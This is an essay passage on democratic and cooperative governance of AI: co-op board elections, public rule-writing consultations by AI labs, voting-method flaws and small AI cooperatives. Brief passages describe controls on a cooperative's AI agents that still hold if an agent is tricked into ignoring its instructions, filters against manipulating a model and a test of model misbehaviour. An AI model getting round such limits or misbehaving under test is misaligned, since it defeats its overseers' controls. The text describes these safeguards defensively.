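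Some evidence fits this. The chair of Kauai's electric cooperative told ILSR that turnout jumps when prices are too high or an issue is controversial. At New Hampshire Electric Co-op, turnout rose by a third when the ballot included a plan to support rural broadband, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *N.H. Electric Co-op Rejects Broadband Bylaw Change, But Efforts May Continue*. The board advised against the plan, but members voted for it 4,599 to 2,539, just short of the two-thirds majority it needed. American Banker's *A Toast to Those Who Aren't So Apathetic After All* describes how members of a Maine credit union unexpectedly stopped it from converting to a savings bank, although management had the money and controlled the publicity.

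Members have sometimes removed a whole board. In 1983 a coalition of Black and white customers replaced the directors of Dixie Electric in Louisiana, and their bills later fell, according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. Members of Delta, another Southern cooperative, had a similar legal right to vote, but when they tried the same thing that year, the all-white board walked out of the meeting and re-elected itself.

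The Kauai chair called it convenient for directors to believe that low turnout proves satisfaction, and suggested that members might equally be frustrated or feel unable to judge the candidates. Many electric cooperative members don't know they are members. Smith rejects the idea that low turnout amounts to consent, because many boards have designed their elections to discourage competition. Pedernales Electric in Texas shows how long misconduct can last under such a board. Its manager was taking hundreds of thousands of dollars, and members began to find out only after one asked about rooftop solar panels and couldn't get the directors' names. It then took newspapers, legislators and lawsuits to force the board out.

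Even a failed challenge can change a board's behavior. In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, became the first person in 71 years to run against a sitting director of Jackson Energy in Kentucky. He wanted the cooperative to lend members money for insulation and other improvements and let them repay it through their electricity bills. He lost by 740 votes to 151, and many of the votes against him were proxies that the cooperative had collected and handed out at the meeting. Soon afterward the cooperative banned proxies, and in 2010 it began a trial of the loans. An incumbent lost his seat in 2013. The timing suggests that Wilson's campaign had some effect, though the cooperative might have made some of these changes anyway.

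A better test would compare many cooperatives over time to see whether those where challengers can easily run charge less or have fewer scandals than others. Turnout alone can't answer this question, because members may stay at home either because they are content or because they are discouraged. The individual cases suggest that the threat of removal works best when members notice a problem themselves, can get a candidate onto the ballot, and vote under rules the board doesn't control.

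A frontier lab would do worst on the first of these. Electricity customers see a bill every month, and the Maine credit union had to tell its members that it wanted to convert. Users of an AI model would notice higher prices or more refusals, and could well revolt over them. They probably wouldn't notice if the lab cut its safety tests short or protected the model's weights poorly, so a board that neglected safety and security to keep prices low might be re-elected comfortably.

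## Experiments in letting the public write rules for AI models

A developer can avoid low turnout by recruiting a sample of people and asking them how its model should behave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each done this with about a thousand people or more. Ordinary people can write usable rules, and training a model on those rules changes it. But in each trial the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

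### Recent consultations

In December 2025, Anthropic held its largest consultation, inviting Claude users over one week to tell an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers replies from 159 countries in 70 languages. This is encouraging for anyone planning a very large membership, because it shows that a company can quickly collect tens of thousands of people's views in their own words. But the interviews covered general hopes and fears rather than particular rules for Claude, and people who avoid AI had no chance to answer.

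The rules are in a new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of training. The constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits many contributors inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models.

By May 2026 Anthropic had also met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. At one meeting, participants discussed how a mentor can act as a person's external conscience, which led Anthropic to try giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved much less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause made the difference. Outsiders can clearly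 contribute good ideas this way, but Anthropic chooses whom to invite, and a theologian does not speak for everyone who shares her religion. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an anthropologist warns that drawing on religion can favor some traditions and distort others.

OpenAI rewrote its model specification in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, but OpenAI staff decide what happens to the replies. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

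OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This new approach may make public input harder to use. Most people would approve of "care" as a value, but their approval gives the developer little guidance on what a caring model should do when a user wants to quit a job or stop taking a medicine.

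Snohomish County, Washington, recently asked much more of its participants when it drew 40 residents at random to consider how the county should use AI. Over three weekends they spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The assembly is evidence that randomly chosen people can handle the subject, but because they advised on county services, it doesn't show whether a lab could train a model on their conclusions.

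### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project made the first full attempt to train a model on the public's own words. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the procedure is still worth studying in full.

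A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's statements. They had to agree, disagree or pass on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Some of the 21 could conflict, such as one that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

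The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275. They also cut requests that a constitution alone could not satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity. On average, each participant voted on fewer than 40 statements.

To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The score of a statement s is then

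GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 99% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.59, even if the first group is twice as large and 86% of all participants therefore agree. Multiplying the two figures stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one.

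Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas to keep the two texts comparable and the training reliable. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in each group. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

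The researchers trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds. They used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against the principles and the developer trains it toward the ones it picks.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also tended to encourage good behavior, whereas Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behavior.

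| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every group |
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 6 | 8 (no significant difference) |

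Public input apparently did not make the model less capable, and may have made it fairer. The public model matched political opinions less closely because it more often declined to give an opinion on politics. It was more willing than the standard model to answer questions about factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

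Human raters also compared the models' safety. The standard model scored 22 points higher on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought was safer. The difference was only just statistically significant.

The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the wording of those constitutions very probably caused the differences in behavior. But Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether the public model obeyed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) noted the following year that nobody had yet investigated this.

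The participants had no say over any released model, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. Anthropic's current constitution is a long document that explains the reasons behind its rules, so a list of one-line statements chosen by vote would be hard to fit into it.

### OpenAI's ranking survey

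In 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write principles. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, as it mentioned when it released an earlier version of its specification. For the main survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

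Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they saw four possible answers, three of them written to reflect different views. They ranked the answers, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer.

To find out what its specification implied for the same prompts, the company then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the specification and rank the same four answers. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

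The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random ranking would score 50%. The best achievable score depends on how often participants agreed with each other, since no single ranking can match the rankings of two people who disagree. OpenAI also points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the specification. Some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

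OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but a researcher could not read the responses of a million people.

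Some proposals clarified the wording of the specification, while others changed its principles. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some for the next version, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules at the top of the specification, which users and businesses cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

There was a reasonable argument for caution, because participants judged each answer by itself. Someone who approved of a tailored political message had not considered what would happen if a model wrote millions of them, and someone who approved of an erotic story had not weighed the risk to children. OpenAI could have raised these concerns with the participants and asked again, but it did not check its final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds.

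### Meta's community forums

Meta's community forums gave participants a chance to reconsider their views. The company worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys people, gives them balanced information, has them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. A forum in late 2022 brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, a second forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be.

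After the discussions, majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots, and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users are told. The method only counted opinions before and after the discussions, which showed how they changed but did not produce a set of rules. Meta decided what to do with the results. Ovadya and colleagues say the forums were meant to be representative but only informed Meta's policies and products, which makes it hard to trace any particular change in a Meta model to what participants said.

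### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale for comparing such trials by how much power a company or government hands over. They took the idea from the levels used to describe self-driving cars. They count a process as democratic if participants are equals at some essential stage, so inviting selected clergy to a meeting or opening a comment form would not qualify.

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
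|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Anthropic's talks with religious scholars; OpenAI's 2026 request for comments |
| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Collective Constitutional AI; OpenAI's 2025 survey; Meta's forums; the Snohomish assembly |
| L2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure set in advance | None of these trials |
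| L3 | Makes binding decisions on a question the company has put to it | None of these trials |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part | A cooperative whose members can change its rules |

Ovadya and colleagues assigned levels to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, Meta's forums and the Oversight Board. The other levels follow from their definitions. The researchers say Anthropic's trial could have reached L2 if the company had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. Neither step would have needed new technology.

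Facebook's user votes show that a system's formal level can be misleading. Enough comments automatically triggered a vote, which put the system at L4 on paper, but the turnout requirement made the votes advisory in practice.

A high level is not always a good sign either. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Making a decision binding could also do harm if participants are badly informed or easily manipulated. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of a process, the company's ability to bind itself to the result, and public trust.

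They think companies have the most reason to share power when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is setting the safety tests that a new model must pass before release. Most of the trials instead covered questions about tone and content.

### Where people disagree

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed with each other surprisingly strongly. Huang and colleagues measured division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of about 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passed.

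Their suggestion that public input might transcend partisan divisions seems too hopeful, because much of the agreement may come from how general the statements were. Nearly everybody wants an AI to be respectful, including people who would disagree about whether a joke about the pope is respectful. When OpenAI's participants judged actual answers, they immediately disagreed over politics and sex.

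Other studies have found large differences between countries. The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. People everywhere tended to save more lives rather than fewer, but the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers who found the website, and the dilemmas were artificial, so the results are better evidence of differences in moral intuition than of what people want from a chatbot.

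For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The models' rankings depended partly on who rated them. A lab that lets its users vote therefore influences the results when it chooses where to recruit members.

Surveys of about 1,000 people are too small to establish how much countries differ. If a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 each. A percentage based on 37 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of around 16 points. Huang and colleagues had enough Americans to compare large groups, but they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group for privacy and ethical reasons, so their analysis doesn't show whether poorer or older participants wanted different rules.

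### How counting can erase a minority

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitutional process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because group-aware consensus required far more than a majority and gave either opinion group something close to a veto. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 3% of participants are blind, spread evenly across the two groups, and all of them object to a statement that the AI should answer with diagrams whenever possible. If everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, close to the highest score in the trial.

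Rules that matter greatly to a few people face the opposite problem. If blind participants propose that every image should come with a description, and half of the others pass because they have no opinion, the statement will fall well short of the cutoff. Huang's participants adopted a principle on access for people with disabilities, so some of these rules can succeed when other voters are sympathetic. A less popular minority, such as former prisoners, might get less support. The trial gave every vote equal weight, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have given more weight to the people with the most at stake.

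How much agreement a rule needs also depends on the number of groups, a technical setting that few participants would ever notice. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups barely passes. If the software had sorted the same people into five groups, each with 85% support, the statement would score 0.44 and fail.

An average can also hide poor results for a minority. Suppose a specification matches the rankings of 70% of people nine times in ten, but those of the other 30% only 57% of the time, barely better than chance when ranking pairs of answers. The average is still about 80%. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view." Much would depend on the weights. On whether to help a teenager find contraception, for example, a position halfway between the two sides might satisfy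 neither.

Even a simple majority vote on each rule can produce a set of rules that contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three equal groups of members vote as follows:

| | Answer every medical question | Questions about lethal doses are medical | Answer questions about lethal doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No | No |
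| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's votes are consistent, but a model could not follow all three majority decisions. An 85% threshold would prevent this contradiction, because at least 70% of voters would then accept both of the first two statements, and therefore the third. It would not settle how to balance two popular but competing aims, such as being frank and being kind. Huang and colleagues left those choices to the model, and say that in practice such choices would need much more human input.

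Some disagreements don't need a collective answer, and OpenAI has suggested that it might eventually offer several sets of defaults to suit different values. If each country set its own, though, a national majority could still impose its views on minorities. Separate defaults also wouldn't work for rules against helping with attacks on power grids, since the victims might live in another country.

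### What a sample of the public cannot do

Sampling has advantages over an open vote. The organizers decide whom to invite, so a bloc of 40,000 fans or a million fake accounts cannot join on their own. A random sample of a thousand people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, far better than a ballot in which fewer than one in a thousand take part. A small assembly has time to learn about the subject but can easily leave out minorities. A purely random group of 40 has about a 45% chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 2% of the population. Organizers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups qualify.

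These trials don't show how well such protections would work under pressure, because companies could ignore the participants' advice and so nobody had much reason to lobby or bribe them. If 40 people could decide whether a frontier model went on sale, its developer and its competitors would have strong reasons to find out who they were and try to influence them.

The participants' role also ended once they had answered. They had no continuing membership, so they could not call another meeting when the company dropped a proposal. They also had no budget to hire someone to test the model and no power to dismiss anyone. A cooperative's members have these powers, at least on paper, even if few use them. The trials are good evidence about how to draft rules but very weak evidence about how members would behave with authority over a lab.

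Above all, the companies set the agenda. Anthropic asked participants to write principles for a chatbot, OpenAI asked them to rank answers to prompts it had selected, and Meta asked them to discuss features it might want to offer. None of them asked participants whether the company should build a more powerful model, how much it should spend on safety or whether it should publish the weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run, and worry that it could distract attention from those decisions.

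Some campaigners want the public to take up those larger questions without waiting for a lab to ask. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of both labs and governments, on how fast frontier AI should advance. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community and global assemblies to have a regular place in international AI governance. An independent assembly could choose its own questions, but it would rely on governments or labs to act on its answers.

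## AI cooperatives now operating

A few organizations give their users more direct control than an independent assembly does, at least over the service they use. An assembly can choose its own questions, but it relies on others to act on its answers. All these organizations are tiny compared with a frontier lab, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the people who founded or run them. Only READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative whose software transcribes old handwriting, trains its own models. The chatbot services run models made by other organizations.

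### The Inference Cooperative

Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chatbot running within a day or two. He built it from existing open-source software, and an AI agent wrote the code that connected the pieces. Schneider explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that he chose inference because its cost rises with use, so a cooperative can start without much capital.

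Members of the Inference Cooperative choose what to pay, from $5 a month upward, and many pay $15, according to the cooperative's *AI, governed together*. Whatever they pay, all members get a vote and $15 of monthly credit, which they can spend in the chatbot or in their own software. Members who need more can buy extra credit.

This works only if some members pay extra or leave credit unused. Suppose half of 100 members pay $5 and the other half pay $15. The cooperative collects $1,000 and gives out $1,500 of credit. If a dollar of credit costs it a dollar, it loses money whenever members use more than two-thirds of their credit. The cooperative expects to have to change the scale as usage grows, and has promised that members will decide how. That could be its first difficult vote, because members who pay $5 and use all their credit have the most to lose.

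Members decide together which models the service offers, and each member picks one of them for each conversation. Someone who cares most about privacy can use a model inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the cooperative cannot read. Others can choose models that run on renewable electricity or models that public institutions developed. Schneider had looked for a provider that offered everything he wanted and couldn't find one, so members may still have to choose between privacy and renewable electricity, but each can make that choice individually, without a vote.

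The models run on other companies' computers. One host the cooperative uses for its own agents is GreenPT, whose *privacy-first AI on renewable energy* advertises European servers and 100% renewable energy. Members can vote to leave a host like this, but they rely largely on the host's own account of where its electricity comes from.

#### From founder to members

Schneider's first charter gave him all the power but required that to change once the cooperative had 50 members. It reached 50 in about a month, and the members agreed to a new charter. They can now adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as general manager, though they had not tried to dismiss him when he wrote his account in November.

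A membership trigger is a neat way to handle the early period, when somebody has to write the rules but there are no members to vote on them. A founder who wanted to stay in charge could stop admitting members at 49, though Schneider didn't. A lab that copied the idea could add a fixed date, so that members took over when either condition was met.

The Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group* records that members used their new authority on November 25 to approve the duties of a group that studies where the cooperative should run its models. Any member can join the group. It finds out what members want, proposes new hosts or equipment, and helps with the technical work if the membership agrees. It is also responsible for any computers the cooperative comes to own.

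Members must approve any change to the computing infrastructure. If they don't reach consensus on the group's proposals, the group goes dormant until there is real demand for it. This seems sensible for a volunteer body, though it favors the hosts the cooperative already uses.

Approving a committee's duties is a modest use of power. The cooperative hasn't yet faced a member vote that the manager opposes, or a popular policy that costs more than members are willing to pay.

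#### Metagov's role

The Inference Cooperative operates under the fiscal sponsorship of Metagov, a nonprofit research network that studies online governance, and is not a separate legal cooperative. A fiscal sponsor normally takes legal responsibility for a project and receives its money. Schneider says members still fully govern the project in practice.

This arrangement prevents members from voting themselves the kind of windfall that ended many building societies. American nonprofit law restricts what Metagov can do with charitable assets, so members could not sell the service and share the proceeds. But they can dismiss the manager, Schneider, only if Metagov respects the charter, and he is one of Metagov's leaders. Although nothing suggests that he would resist a vote to dismiss him, a larger cooperative would be unwise to let its manager also help run the organization that is legally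 responsible for it.

#### Limits on its own agents

The Inference Cooperative uses four AI agents to help run its service. Its *Agentic systems* lists what each one can do and who may give it instructions.

The strongest agent, Inferencebot, monitors the service, makes backups and handles the technical side of membership. It takes instructions only from the general manager and one other named account. It holds many of the administrative passwords and can enter the other agents' accounts, but it does not have root access (complete control of the machine), which a person keeps.

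The other three have narrower jobs. One answers technical questions from any member in a particular chat room but cannot open files or run commands. Another helps with design and can edit the cooperative's public documents. The third drafts social media posts and can publish one only after the general manager approves that exact draft with a thumbs-up.

Each of these three can spend at most $5 on models every 30 days. The cooperative enforces the cap in the gateway that every request passes through, so the cap still applies if someone tricks an agent into ignoring its instructions. The cooperative keeps confidential member records on a different server from the agents.

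These are good precautions against a confused or hijacked agent. They also leave much practical control with the general manager, who directs the most powerful agent. If the members dismissed Schneider, his successor would need the passwords and root access to take over that control.

### Public AI and the makers of Apertus

Public AI runs a much larger service than the Inference Cooperative, but its users have fewer formal powers. It is best known for offering Apertus, a Swiss model trained by others. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists the model's developers as two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing center.

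Swiss public money paid for Apertus. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the model took about 6 million hours of processor time in its final training run and perhaps 10 million in all. At commercial prices, that would have cost between $36 million and $100 million. About 20 researchers spent most of six months on the model, and some 80 others helped. The team removed more than 2.5 million documents from the training data because website owners did not want AI developers to use their work.

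The team also wrote an eleven-article charter for the model, with principles such as personal autonomy and sustainability. It trained Apertus on the charter much as Anthropic had trained a model on the public's constitution, but the Apertus team wrote the principles itself and then asked roughly 140 Swiss residents what they thought of them. Average agreement was 97%, but asking people whether they agree with principles this general is a weak test.

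The developers of Apertus say they intend to involve more people in revising the charter, but for now they make the decisions themselves. Sanders and Schneier, who support publicly developed AI, report that the scientists did not want to complicate their project with political input or give up authority over it. Swiss taxpayers therefore fund Apertus but have far less influence over it than over a municipal water company.

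Public AI launched its service in September 2025, on the day Apertus was released. Public AI says it had more than 15,000 users and 40 volunteers in the first week. It has since added models from Singapore, Spain and elsewhere. In July 2026 it began offering Apertus 1.5, which can handle images and much longer documents.

#### Its legal form

Schneider, who advised the founders of Public AI, calls it a consumer cooperative. Public AI's *About us* describes it as a nonprofit project with Metagov as its fiscal sponsor, and names three funders: the Center for Cultural Innovation, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute. civictech.guide's *Public AI Inference Utility*, a directory entry from March 2026, also lists it as a nonprofit with Metagov as its parent.

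Schneider may have been thinking of the Swiss Public Inference Utility, a cooperative founded to work with the Apertus team. Sanders and Schneier think such a body may be needed because maintaining a public model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance academic careers. The utility's existence does not make Public AI's users members of a cooperative.

The Inference Cooperative and Public AI therefore share a sponsor, and Schneider has helped with both. They are better seen as two projects from the same small group than as independent evidence that the model is spreading.

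#### The system prompt

When it launched, Public AI had one system prompt for Switzerland and another for Singapore. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) invites users to "decide as a community what the system prompt should be." The announcement did not specify who belongs to the community or how its members would settle a disagreement. Anyone can propose a change to the service's open-source code, but the people who run the service control which changes go live.

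Even a binding vote on the prompt would have limited effects. The Swiss prompt could tell Apertus to answer in the user's language or to give both sides' arguments before a referendum, but it could not supply knowledge the model lacks or reliably undo its training.

Public AI's organizers also choose filters outside the model. *Behind the scenes* (2026), published by Public AI, describes how one organizer worked with an Amazon engineer over Slack to set up Amazon's tools for blocking abuse, personal information and attempts to manipulate the model. A filter can block an answer the model would have given, so it can matter as much to users as the prompt does. Nobody would want to vote on the more technical parts of this work, but deciding what counts as abuse isn't purely technical.

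Donors also have some influence over a free service. Amazon provided about $124,000 of computing credits to run Apertus in Zurich for the first three months, and clusters backed by Intel later took on much of the computing. Public AI spread its traffic over several partners, so no single one could have shut it down. In 2025 it said it was considering advertising and paid tiers to cover its long-term costs. Subscribers could become voting members, which would make Public AI much more like the cooperative Schneider describes.

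### READ-COOP

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, a service that turns scans of handwritten documents into text. The service grew out of a research project that received about €8 million from the European Union. When the grant ended in 2019, universities and archives founded the cooperative in Innsbruck to keep the service going. By the mid-2020s the cooperative had more than 200 members in about 30 countries. Most were archives, libraries and universities, although individuals can also join.

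A share costs a few hundred euros for an individual and €1,000 or more for an institution. If 200 members had each bought the minimum, they would have contributed at most a few hundred thousand euros, a small fraction of what the EU had already spent. READ-COOP began charging for the service in late 2020 and now covers its costs mainly by selling credits and subscriptions to users, many of whom are not members.

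It is a European cooperative society, a legal form the EU created for cooperatives with members in several countries. Each member of such a society has one vote unless its statutes provide otherwise. National law may allow extra votes, up to a limit of five, for members who use the cooperative more, but not for those who contribute more capital. The members elect a board, and the board's managers and engineers decide how to train and price the models.

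READ-COOP's members have a say in which models are trained, a power that members of the Inference Cooperative lack. They elect the board of an organization that trains its own models, including general ones for many kinds of handwriting. If members thought it was neglecting Arabic manuscripts, for example, they could press the board to spend more on them or elect directors who would.

Users can also train models for their own collections. An archive with thousands of letters by one clerk typically needs to transcribe between 5,000 and 15,000 words by hand. Transkribus uses those pages to train a model that transcribes the rest, and the archive decides whether to share the model. The archive can do all this as a customer, without being a member or having a vote.

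The archive does depend on READ-COOP afterward, because it can export its transcriptions but can't take the trained model to another service. Hansmann thought this kind of lock-in could make customer ownership worthwhile. An archive that has spent years building models on Transkribus has good reason to want a say in the service's prices.

The most detailed account of READ-COOP, *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (2025) by Melissa Terras and colleagues, presents it as a way to keep research tools available after their grants run out. Several of those colleagues help to run the cooperative, but its seven years of operation are evidence for this view. Transkribus still works, while many tools from academic projects disappear when their funding ends.

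The implications of READ-COOP's success for a general-purpose model are less clear. Nearly all its members want accurate text at a low price, and Hansmann, like Hart and Moore, thinks this kind of agreement makes member ownership work. They don't have to decide whether Transkribus should discuss abortion or help someone study viruses. Handwriting models are also cheap enough to train that members never have to give investors control.

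### Data cooperatives

Data cooperatives let people decide together who may use information about them. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores people's health data and lets them choose which studies may use it. Thousands of hay fever sufferers recorded their symptoms through it for a study by Bern's university hospital. The members were deciding about research access and had no AI model to govern.

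Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, belongs to local tribes and is not a cooperative, but it has trained an AI system to transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days for the system to learn from. Te Hiku has kept control of the data so that outside companies cannot simply take it. It could keep that control because large collections of transcribed Māori speech were scarce.

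Data cooperatives are likely to have most influence where their data is hard to replace, as with medical records or languages with few speakers. An association of bloggers would have much less bargaining power, because a lab that couldn't use its members' posts could train on billions of other pages. Refusal also works only before a model is trained, since a member who later withdraws her data cannot remove what the model has learned from it.

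People can also help train a model without getting any say in it. In September 2026 the Apertus team agreed to take voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss privacy company Proton (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). The feedback may well improve Apertus, but the researchers will decide how to use it.

### What members control

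| Organization | Model choice | System prompt | Further training | Original training | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Cooperative | Members decide the list; each member picks from it | Probably, through a binding policy | None so far | None | Members can drop a model from their service |
| Public AI | Organizers decide the list; each user picks from it | Users can make suggestions; organizers control the result | None | None | Organizers can drop a model from the service |
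| READ-COOP | Staff and users supply the models; each user picks one | Little to decide in a handwriting model | Any user can train a model on their own pages | Staff decide, under a board that members elect | The board can have a READ-COOP model switched off |
| Data cooperatives | None | None | Members can offer or refuse data | Members can offer or refuse data | Members can refuse new uses, but cannot undo training |

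The Inference Cooperative and Public AI can stop offering a model, but that is a much weaker power than withdrawing it from use everywhere. Anyone can download Apertus and run it elsewhere, and *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in its first year. If Public AI found a dangerous flaw in Apertus, it could protect its own users but not anyone who already had a copy, and even the Swiss developers could not recall those copies.

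Unlike subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT, members of a cooperative that uses published weights can keep running an old version of a model after its developer stops supporting it, for as long as they can pay for computers. This would help members whose work depends on a particular model. According to Public AI's figures, the Amazon credits paid for three groups of eight processors, at about $14,000 per group each month. At that rate, the Inference Cooperative would need more than 900 members paying $15 a month to keep one group running, before any other costs. A small cooperative could use cheaper equipment or a smaller model, or share a host with other customers.

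### How much influence buyers have

Supporters of cooperatives disagree about whether running somebody else's models is worthwhile. Schneider half-seriously presents his account as an apology and says he would be appalled if a friend founded an AI startup. He also concedes that the models his cooperative uses are "stained by stolen data and dirty energy." Despite such doubts, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium held a conference on cooperative AI in Istanbul in November 2025. Hadfield's *Co-op Congress* (2026) reports that a session at Britain's Co-op Congress in June 2026 considered how to expand cooperatively owned digital services and AI.

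The case against this approach is that the developer makes the most important decisions before a cooperative gets the model. The developer chooses the data, decides which abilities to build and trains the model to refuse certain requests. Schneider's members can choose between a Chinese model and a Swiss one, but they cannot ask for one with the Chinese model's ability and Swiss rules on data.

Schneider replies that a cooperative can demand more as its purchasing power and expertise grow. Pooling also makes computing cheaper. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues that Public AI reduces duplication by combining demand from several countries, since many users can share processors that would otherwise sit idle. AWS has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, and GAD's banks shared computers for much the same reason.

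The Inference Cooperative now has negligible purchasing power. Fifty members paying $15 a month would bring in $9,000 a year, less than a tenth of what each of Anthropic's larger customers spends. With a million members, it would collect $180 million a year, which would make it a valuable customer for any company that hosts models. It could then reasonably ask for audits of privacy and electricity use.

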